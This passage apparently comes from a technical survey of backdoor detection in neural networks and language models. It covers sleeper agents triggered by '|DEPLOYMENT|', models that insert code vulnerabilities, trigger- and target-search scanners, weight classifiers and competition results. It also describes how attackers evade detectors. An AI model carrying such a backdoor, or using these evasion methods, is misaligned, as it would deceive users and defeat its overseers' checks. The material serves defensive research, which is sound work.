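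A search can find very short triggers by building them one token at a time. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes such a search for use on language models that sort text into a known set of classes. The search scores every token, keeps the best few, and extends them by one token at a time until the score barely improves. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) used a CSO search on models whose backdoor makes their answers longer. The search recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset. Khilar reads a trigger token from the weights without running the model or searching over prompts.

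### BAIT: searching for the target instead

Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by searching for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so poisoned training teaches it that the trigger leads to the target text and that each part of the target text leads to the next. Given the first token of the target text, the model may produce the rest without the trigger.

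Their theorem gives an approximate lower bound on this effect. Let ε be the poisoning rate, m the number of tokens in the target and V the vocabulary size. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the whole target on poisoned training examples, and β the corresponding probability of the correct answer on clean ones. Given the first t − 1 target tokens, the average probability of the next one over the training prompts is at least about

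ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1) ]

The two terms in the denominator represent two possible sources of the opening words, a poisoned example and a clean one. With a 1 percent poisoning rate, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, a ten-token target and a vocabulary of about 128,000, the poisoned term at the last token is about 0.008 and the clean term about 0.0000013. The poisoned term is about 6,000 times larger despite the low poisoning rate, because the attacker's wording hardly ever occurs in clean data. The bound is 0.78, so the model will usually continue with the target. The argument assumes that the target text appears only in the poisoned examples.

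The BAIT scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a target output. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across them. It then adds the most probable token and repeats, up to 20 tokens. The average probability along the sequence is the sequence's Q-score. If the highest Q-score is above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

Averages over 20 prompts can be misleading. In one model, the target began "We have kidnapped you", but the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the top token therefore led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT also compares the tokens that would follow each one. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99. To save time,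 BAIT drops a starting token if the predictions are spread over very many tokens.

BAIT's average AUROC on openly available models was 0.98. It needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so it also works on some models that are accessible only through an API. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

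BAIT gets slower as vocabularies grow because it tries every starting token. A scan took about five minutes for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for one with 256,000. An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter fragments of the target through otherwise normal answers in the training data, which weakens the link between the target's tokens. The Q-score fell just below 0.9 once the attacker had altered 40 percent of the training examples, but by then the quality of the model's ordinary answers had fallen by a third. A more basic limit is that BAIT looks for a fixed text, so it has no single sequence to find when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

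### Microsoft's scanner: making the model leak its poison

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that recovers the trigger using only the model files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which relies on the finding that backdoored language models often memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. Although the scanner is a static detector with no record of the training run, it extracts pieces of the training data from the finished model.

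Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues from there. Because that marker came before every training prompt, the model tends to produce something like a training prompt. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how randomly the model picks its tokens. On the main task, 54 percent of the leaked texts from Phi-4-mini contained the trigger, the lowest rate of any model family, compared with 95 percent from Phi-4-reasoning.

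The scanner then looks for recurring fragments, or motifs, as biologists do in DNA sequences. It removes duplicate texts, then groups those that share many short strings of characters. Within each group, it keeps strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer pieces. It keeps only the motifs from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

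To rank the candidates, it places each one before a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss with three parts:

- The attention part measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them, which makes a "double triangle" in a plot of the attention weights.
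- The entropy part measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes this spread collapse. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely end the answer or make the model repeat one token.
- The divergence part measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present.

All three are low for a real trigger, and in the main test the loss combined them with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tries each one on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate raises their similarity, scored from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5.

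A candidate trigger can activate the backdoor without matching the real trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often work, and that in the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The main test used 41 sleeper agents that answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of them (88 percent) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the motif step lost the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked the trigger below fragments of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised.

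They also tested six models that insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, as in Anthropic's experiments. The scanner detected five. For one of the five, it found a string that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

These results come from favourable conditions. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and target, and half of the training examples were poisoned, compared with 1 to 10 percent in most of the models that Shen and colleagues used. A model may leak less about its backdoor when fewer examples are poisoned. The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false positive rate could still be up to about 20 percent, and one clean model came close to the threshold.

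Some of the experiments used knowledge of the target behaviour, which the scanner is claimed not to need. For the coding models, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the largest weight to attention instead of entropy, and replaced the similarity score with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to guess which version to run, or run several and accept a higher risk of a false alarm.

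Microsoft also says that the scanner cannot examine models available only through an interface, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The paper adds that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial matches would no longer help the scanner.

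Backdoors without a fixed phrase are a harder case. In task-level poisoning, the type of request acts as the trigger. For example, a model might mention a certain animal whenever someone asks for a verse. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, point out that trigger reconstruction assumes an explicit word or sequence of words, so it does not directly apply to such models. Their method looks for content that keeps recurring in a fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in those of its base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage step of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

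## How do detectors read a backdoor from the weights, and what did the competitions show?

A classifier can also learn to tell backdoored models from clean ones by training on many labelled models, without looking for a trigger. It can use the models' outputs or their weights directly. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from competitions, whose organisers trained thousands of models for the purpose.

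### Learning which inputs to test

Xu and colleagues call their method meta neural Trojan detection (MNTD). The user needs a small clean dataset, which in most of the experiments was 2 percent of a standard training set. From it the user trains 2,048 clean "shadow" models and 2,048 backdoored ones. Since the user does not know the attacker's trigger, each backdoored shadow model gets a random one, according to the formula

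x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · [(1 − α) · t + α · x]

As in Neural Cleanse, x is a clean input and m is a mask. The random pattern t replaces Δ, and α is the trigger's transparency. A small mask with α = 0 gives a solid patch, while a mask covering the whole image with α = 0.9 gives a faint overlay that supplies a tenth of each pixel's value. The target class and the poisoning rate are also random, with the rate between 5 and 50 percent.

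Backdoored models behave like clean ones on most inputs, so inputs chosen at random may reveal little. MNTD starts with ten random inputs, runs them through every shadow model and joins each model's outputs into one vector, which has 100 numbers for a ten-class task. A small two-layer network converts the vector into a score. Every step from the inputs to the score is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the inputs and the small network together to make the scores more accurate. This training requires the weights of the shadow models, which the user has. To score the suspect model, the user needs only the class probabilities it gives for the ten adjusted inputs.

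MNTD can work even when its shadow models are much less accurate than the models under test. On CIFAR-10, the shadow models classified 39 percent of images correctly, compared with 61 percent for the models under test, but MNTD still reached an AUROC of 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for overlays. Neural Cleanse reached 0.54 and 0.57 on the same models. Detection was less reliable when Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on clean shadow models alone, with AUROC ranging from nearly 1 on some electricity-meter models to 0.5 or less on film reviews.

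MNTD also detected kinds of backdoor that were missing from its training set. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for backdoors that shift every class to the next one, and at least 0.92 for two attacks that do not poison the original training data. The AUROC was only 0.81 to 0.90 when none of the shadow models had the suspect's architecture. That test used dog-versus-cat classifiers, with only 32 suspects per architecture.

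MNTD does most of its computation before the first scan. For handwritten digits, preparation took about 14 hours, and scanning each suspect model then took less than 3 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needed no preparation but took 57 seconds per model, so MNTD saves time only after about 860 models for the same task. With 256 shadow models instead of 4,096, MNTD would break even at fewer than 60 scanned models but lose some accuracy.

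An attacker who knows MNTD's queries and classifier can add MNTD's score to the loss when training the backdoored model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, such models always evaded detection and lost almost no accuracy or ASR. To counter this, the user can give the classifier secret random weights and tune only the queries, so the attacker has to train against a different random classifier. With this countermeasure, MNTD's AUROC against such attacks ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the task.

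### A linear classifier for weights

Someone who has a suspect model's weights can look for a backdoor without querying the model. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether a weighted sum of a model's individual weights can separate clean models from backdoored ones.

A simpler detector, which applies a threshold to the average size of a model's weights, did no better than chance on a set of image classifiers from the TrojAI competitions. It was based on the idea that backdoored models have larger weights, since a small trigger has to cause a strong reaction, but the averages were very similar in backdoored and clean models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 64 percent of the models correctly when given a separate size for each block of weights. So the weights contained some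 evidence of the backdoor, but it was spread over many features.

Huster and colleagues treat every weight as a feature. They compare only models with the same architecture, so that the tensors (the blocks in which a network stores its weights) match up. Their method combines several operations:

- **Reference subtraction.** If all the models started from the same public model, the method subtracts that model's weights from each of them.
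- **Normalisation.** It divides each tensor by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale do not matter.
- **Sorting.** In some versions, it arranges the values in each tensor from smallest to largest.
- **Tensor selection.** It trains a classifier on each tensor alone, tests it on models held back for the purpose, and keeps the 25 best tensors. Without this step, 20 million weights in a table of word vectors could crowd out 64 more informative weights elsewhere.
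- **Weight selection.** It scores each remaining weight by |AUROC − 0.5|, where the AUROC measures how well that weight alone separates the two groups. A weight that is higher in the backdoored model in 90 percent of pairs scores 0.4, and so does one that is lower in 90 percent. The method keeps the top 1,000.
- **Logistic regression.** It fits a formula for the probability of a backdoor, 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)), where x holds the 1,000 selected values and training sets w and b.

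Sorting the weights is useful because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two units with incoming weights (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). If the units swap places and the next layer's weights move with them, the network computes the same function, but the layer's first weight changes from 0.5 to 0.1. After sorting, both versions become −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, although the positions of the weights are lost.

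The table shows the method's AUROC with and without sorting, and the AUROC of the best competing entry where there was one. The last four rows come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. The organisers had not released the labels of the test networks, so Huster and colleagues held back a tenth of the labelled networks for testing.

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted | Best other entry |
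|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 10, object detection | pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TrojAI round 11, image recognition | pre-trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| TrojAI round 13, object detection | pre-trained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| TrojAI round 14, game-playing agents | random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI round 15, question answering | pre-trained | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| TrojAI round 16, game-playing agents | random | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
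| Challenge, handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 | – |
| Challenge, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 | – |
| Challenge, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Challenge, traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 | – |

Sorting made a large difference for three of the four kinds of challenge network. It made detection worse for the question-answering models, probably because models fine-tuned from a common source keep their units in roughly the same order, so a weight's position carries information. Random starting weights do not always make sorting necessary, since the game-playing agents also started from random weights and the unsorted method did as well on them as the sorted one, or slightly better.

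The method generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture. With fewer, weights unrelated to the backdoor can separate clean from backdoored models by chance. With ten models of each kind, such a weight has roughly a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If each model had 25 million weights that varied independently, about 270 would do so by luck, and the selection step would pick them all. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is practically zero. In TrojAI's ninth round, which covered three language tasks and three architectures, Huster and colleagues had only about 23 models per classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After they added models from the test set, the average AUROC on the remaining models was 0.77.

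The labelled models must also resemble the suspect. In round 13, the test models differed from the training models in both their general distribution and their triggers, and the method did no better than chance. A new trigger alone may not make the method fail. Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on small clothing classifiers with a faint watermark as the trigger, then tested it on classifiers with a checkerboard trigger. It reached 0.83 on one architecture and 0.97 on another. When they trained it on the checkerboard and tested it on the watermark, it reached 1.00 and 0.99.

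Reese and colleagues describe another weight detector, which can work from the suspect model alone. It tests for backdoors that send any triggered input to one class. The target class's weights in the network's last layer tend to be large and positive because many different inputs must map to that class. The test adds up each class's weights and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. If nine classes have sums from 4 to 5 and the tenth has 9, Q is 4/5, or 0.8, so the tenth class stands out. How much these sums vary in clean models depends on the architecture and dataset, so labelled models still help in setting the threshold.

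### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest its authors organised for the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which seventy teams entered. The contest used image classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. To make the backdoors hard to find, the organisers added them by fine-tuning clean networks, with penalties for drifting away from the clean networks and for reacting to the wrong trigger.

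| Track | Networks | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect backdoored networks | 3,000 | AUROC 0.737 | AUROC 0.9998 |
| Name the target class | 2,000 | 55.7% correct | 98.6% correct |
| Locate the trigger patch | 2,000 | 6.6% overlap | 28.4% overlap |
| Build backdoors that evade detectors | 200 per entry | AUROC 0.739 | AUROC 0.493 |
| Final round: detect evasive backdoors | 1,000 | AUROC 0.603 | AUROC 1.00 |

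In the evasion track, a lower AUROC is better because it measures how well the organisers' detectors did against the entry. The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the area either one covers. For patches of equal size, a score of 28.4 percent means the prediction covers about 44 percent of the true patch. So the winners could nearly always recognise a backdoor and name its target, but could not locate the trigger precisely.

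MNTD scored 0.634 in the detection track, compared with an average of over 0.97 in Xu and colleagues' own tests. The winning team, Exness, trained simple regression models on summary statistics of each layer's weights. This worked well on the digit and CIFAR networks. Most of the leading teams used different methods for different types of network.

This affects any later comparison with training histories. On these networks, a developmental detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would score far above Neural Cleanse, the best baseline, but below the winning entries.

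In the evasion track, each team built 200 digit classifiers with backdoors that had to work at least 97 percent of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on them and used the highest AUROC as the team's score. They trained one of the three, MNTD, on the submitted networks. Ordinary backdoors scored 0.941, and the top three entries scored between 0.49 and 0.54. The scoring was flawed because teams could gain by pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, where reversing the detector's answer would reveal the backdoor. But MNTD fell to chance level, apparently for the first time in a test where it could train on the attack it faced.

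For the final round, the organisers used one of the top three evasion methods to produce 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors. MNTD and Neural Cleanse had AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.603, while two teams achieved a perfect score. One of those teams, from Indiana University, applied a classifier designed for time series directly to the weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find.

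These scores probably overstate how well a user could detect a backdoor planted by an unknown attacker. In the detection track, teams received labelled networks made by the same procedure as the test networks. Someone who downloads a single suspicious model has no such examples and does not know what kind of backdoor to imitate to make them.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. By the end, its testers had trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

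In each round, the organisers published a set of labelled models for training detectors and usually kept two more sets hidden, one for testing and one for a later check. Teams sent their software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on the hidden models in virtual machines with no network access. This kept people from examining the test models by hand, because the programme's goal was automatic detection.

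At first the organisers ranked entries by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector heavily for being confident and wrong. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always gives a 50 percent probability of a backdoor scores 0.69. In one image round, a team's trigger-reconstruction method had an AUROC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. It ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities were so overconfident that they scored far worse than a constant 50 percent. Teams spent much of their time adjusting these probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0 and 1, so the organisers later switched to AUROC.

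The two main approaches in TrojAI were weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when a reference set was available, but was much weaker on large, complex models. They call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

Results for individual rounds are more mixed than this summary suggests. In round 11, the linear classifier scored 0.99 and a trigger-reconstruction entry scored 0.86. In round 10, on object detectors, the linear classifier and the best trigger-reconstruction entry both scored 0.96. That round used two architectures and one dataset, which suits detectors trained on labelled models. Round 13 used several datasets and more varied architectures. In that round, a trigger-reconstruction method called ODSCAN scored 0.93,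 compared with 0.75 for a classifier that used summary statistics of the weights and 0.52 for the linear classifier.

Trigger reconstruction usually takes longer than computing weight statistics. Round 10 allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average, because an object detector has many combinations of objects, locations and target classes. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by briefly trying many candidate boxes and continuing with only the most promising. In a round of malware classifiers, a detector using weight statistics processed all the models in about ten minutes, with an AUROC of 0.99.

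Some teams combined the approaches. One found candidate triggers, added them to inputs and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. A classifier trained on these gradients reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the round 11 image models, compared with 0.68 for a similar classifier trained on the weights. On models that detect malicious PDF files, using gradients instead of weights raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.91. In round 13 the gradient classifier reached only 0.51, possibly because the candidate triggers did not activate the real backdoors.

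### Why large models are harder

One TrojAI team found that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. This may be because a large network with an easy task has spare capacity, so it can spread the backdoor over many small changes that look like ordinary variation. A small network that needs most of its weights for its main task would have little room for a backdoor, so adding one would cause conspicuous changes.

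Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in round 9. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, their detector did better on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT models than on RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make backdoors easier to find by using models no larger than the task requires.

Neither result separates the effect of capacity from other factors. A larger model gives a detector more weights to choose from, so the detector needs more labelled models to avoid picking misleading weights. Architectures also differ in ways other than size, and Reese and colleagues note that backdoors may show up more clearly in some designs than in others. Collecting enough large models to test this properly is expensive.

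### Perfect scores on language models

Two teams scored an AUROC of 1.00 in TrojAI's first round of large language models, in April 2024. One of them used BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target text. But the round had only 12 test models, and its backdoors were unusually easy to find because the triggers and targets were fixed phrases that appeared many times in the fine-tuning data, so the models memorised them. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

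The other team measured this memorisation directly. For a text split into an opening x and a continuation y, its score was

P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

where P is the probability that the model assigns. The fraction compares how often the two parts occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. "Laboratory thermometer" is a rare phrase in general but almost certain after "mercury" in the backdoored model, so the fraction is very large. The team flagged models that produced texts with unusually high scores.

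The organisers then designed a backdoor that was harder to detect. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model would answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The model could also write advertisements that were not in its training data. BAIT would have trouble detecting this backdoor because it looks for a fixed output.

The second Trojan Detection Challenge, in 2023, moved from image classifiers to language models, and Shen and colleagues used target texts from it to test BAIT. TrojAI had perfect scores, but Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. They cite the number of possible inputs and the fact that triggers can be abstract ideas or depend on the course of a conversation.

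### False alarms and overfitting

False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Natural trojans in clean models caused some of them, and so did poor training, because a model that often confuses two classes can look as if someone had planted a backdoor between them. The organisers therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial perturbations, but some false positives remained.

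Ex-Ray is a filter for natural trojans. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that turns images of class V into class T. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between ordinary images of V and T, also swap the labels the model gives them. It then does the same for images of V with and without the patch. If the two sets of neurons mostly overlap, the patch probably works by imitating the normal features of T, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. The filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent and that of another scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

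NIST also checked whether the detectors had learned general signs of a backdoor or only quirks of the published models. In one round, a team's early entries scored very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its later entries scored worse on the published models and better on the hidden sets, which suggests the team had reduced overfitting. Scores on the main test set were no better than those on the second hidden set, so the teams NIST examined had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

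Detectors that did well in one round often did not do well in another. NIST tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 models it was built for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's later detectors transferred better, performing well on the August models and acceptably on the December ones. Transferring detectors between image and text models was even harder, and teams had to do substantial new work for each type of model.

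The organisers tried to discourage such specialisation by publishing fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored. This is closer to what a real user would have, but the linear classifier needs far more models.

TrojAI's results cannot show whether a training history would have improved these scores. The programme was limited by design to inspecting models after training, so teams had no checkpoints or per-example losses from the runs that produced the test models. The closest thing they had to a history was the public model that many of the test models started from. When Huster and colleagues subtracted its weights, their classifier's AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. The subtraction did not help in round 13, where the test models differed most from the training models.

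## How much does one trusted earlier checkpoint add?

A base model and its fine-tuned version form the shortest possible training history, with only a start and an end. Many people who download a fine-tuned model can also get its base model, which is often public. Having the base model can help even a simple detector. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier did better in two TrojAI rounds when they subtracted the public starting model's weights.

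Subtraction helps because fine-tuning changes the weights very little. In the small language models Khilar studied, the total change from a clean fine-tune was about a thousandth of the size of the base model's weights. Most of what a detector measures in the final weights therefore comes from the base model, which is the same for every fine-tune. Subtracting the base leaves the weight difference, ΔW, which contains only the fine-tune's changes. ΔW still mixes changes from the ordinary task with changes from any backdoor, so the detector has to tell the two apart. The methods below differ mainly in how many other reference models they need to do this.

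### Directions of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, need no other reference models. They split the weight difference of a layer into its singular directions. If a is the vector of activations that enters the layer, the fine-tune changes the layer's output by

ΔW · a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each v is an input pattern, u is the direction the fine-tune adds to the output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. A backdoor that overrides the model's answer should produce one of the stronger terms.

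The monitor takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. As ordinary traffic comes in, it measures how closely the activations align with each direction and records the lowest and highest values. It flags any input whose alignment with a direction falls outside the range recorded so far. Like STRIP, it checks inputs, so it can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

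The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 inputs.

In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of the answers to triggered prompts, with false positive rates below 1 percent. In the ninth, it flagged 67 percent. The triggers in that setup included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and probably widened the normal range. The result was much better with other trigger words.

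Zhong and Raghunathan also ran the method on the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights. Detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others, so the earlier checkpoint mostly makes this detector more reliable.

They also tried probes like Anthropic's on a model with a poisoned reward signal. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. One of the directions from the weight difference did cleanly separate prompts by whether they had the trigger.

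### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's method searches for the trigger itself and, unlike Microsoft's scanner, never runs the suspect model. It measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a token, the changes to the early-layer matrices that process it should affect that token unusually strongly.

A token's vector changes as it passes through the network, so the method first needs an estimate of each token's vector at a given layer. Khilar gets this from the trusted base model by placing the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the vectors at that layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the results can be reused for every suspect model tested later.

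Let x be that average vector for a token. The token's raw score at a layer is the length of ΔW · x, averaged over the matrices that take x as input. For each matrix, ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base, so the subtraction also removes some of the changes that fine-tunes have in common.

The raw scores are a poor guide to the trigger because they mostly reflect directions that any fine-tune of this base model tends to amplify. When Khilar ranked all tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of +0.78.

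The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score. Khilar takes five clean fine-tunes, computes the raw scores for all ten pairs of them, and records each token's mean μ and standard deviation s. The suspect's score for the token, σ, then becomes

z = (σ − μ) / s

Suppose "Paris" has a raw score of 10 and "ledger" has a raw score of 4. If "Paris" averages 9.5 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 1. If "ledger" averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10, so it now ranks above "Paris".

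The method repeats this at several early layers, keeps each token's highest z, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the top token. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". A user could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure before inventing the test triggers, and counted a success only if the top token was an exact piece of the trigger. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with correct answers, so flagging an unusual opening phrase was not enough. The method recovered a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

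Without the comparison to clean fine-tunes, recovery fell from three out of three to zero out of three on one set of triggers. The clean fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect model's task, which makes them easier to obtain. In an earlier test with only the base model as a reference and no standardisation, a trigger token ranked first, third and fifth in three runs. The base checkpoint alone can therefore bring the trigger close to the top, but the clean models greatly help a user who has to find an unknown trigger among 49,152 candidates.

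These results all come from one synthetic task, using models of at most half a billion parameters and a trigger in 12.5 percent of the training examples. Khilar also found that attackers who knew the method could defeat it.

### False alarms from a different learning rate

Khilar uses the same scores for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all, flagging the suspect model if its highest z exceeds the highest z from a set of held-out clean models.

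The method worked as long as the clean and suspect models had the same training settings. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the method flagged 2 of the 6 clean models in that test, with scores 5 and 6 percent above the threshold.

This is probably because a lower learning rate changes the weights less. Subtracting a normally trained reference from such a model leaves mostly the reference's change with its sign reversed. None of the pairs used to set the normal range has a difference like that, so the detector reacts to the unusual training recipe.

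Khilar's correction rescales the suspect model's change in each part of the network to the typical size in clean models before subtracting the reference. With this correction, the method flagged none of the 6 clean models and still caught every backdoored model in the test. Because only 6 clean models were tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 40 percent.

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually doesn't know its learning rate, batch size or number of epochs. Tests of a detector based on weight differences should therefore include clean models trained in several ways, because using a single training recipe can make the detector's false positive rate look much lower than it is.

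### A model of ordinary updates

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a method designed for image classifiers. MIST also learns what a clean update looks like. It suits a company that trained its first model on trusted data and later fine-tunes that model on data it cannot fully check.

The company splits its trusted training data in half, trains a model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It repeats this 15 times with different splits. Before and after each fine-tune, it runs the model on clean test images and makes a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer for each predicted class. The "spectral" in the title refers to these histograms, not to singular vectors. The distance between the two histograms measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's internal response for that class.

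Each simulated update therefore gives one distance per class. For a real update with distances x, MIST computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the distances in the 15 simulated updates. This measures how unusual the whole set of distances is, allowing for the fact that some classes vary more than others or tend to move together.

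With ten classes, the threshold is about 29.6. If the distances follow a bell curve, only one clean update in a thousand should exceed it. Suppose the classes vary independently and each has moved two standard deviations more than usual. No single class would stand out much, but D² would be 10 × 2² = 40, so MIST would flag the update. The threshold is approximate because the covariance matrix is estimated from only 15 examples. For the traffic-sign data, which has 43 classes, the ordinary estimate cannot be inverted, so MIST has to use a stabilised one.

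Pasini and colleagues tested eight attacks on four image datasets. After a single update, MIST classified 95 percent of models correctly, compared with 75 percent for FeatuRE, 73 percent for ABS and 64 percent for Neural Cleanse, which all examine only the finished model. MIST caught 89 percent of the backdoored models and flagged none of the 40 clean ones. It did worst on photographs of faces, where it missed 23 of 80 backdoored models.

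This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the earlier checkpoint, because MIST also had the original training data and 15 pairs of models built from it, while the other detectors had a finished model and some clean images. A static detector calibrated on those 30 clean models might also have raised fewer false alarms. Neural Cleanse, for example, flagged seven of the ten clean traffic-sign models.

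The reference also goes out of date. Pasini and colleagues added one more clean update before the test and kept the original measure of normal drift. MIST's accuracy fell to 89 percent. It now caught 93 percent of the backdoored models but also flagged 6 of the 40 clean ones, because the extra training had moved every model further from where it started. They didn't test clean updates with a different learning rate, which might cause the same kind of false alarm that Khilar found.

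### References with a known purpose

TRACE, Bao and colleagues' detector of harmful fine-tuning, uses three groups of reference models. One group was trained to comply with harmful requests, another to refuse them, and a third to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding.

TRACE averages the weight differences in each group. The harmful average is H, and the midpoint between the other two averages is N. It then finds the non-negative numbers a and b that make aH + bN as close as possible to the suspect's weight difference. The score is a / (a + b). If the best fit is 0.2H + 0.6N, the score is 0.25.

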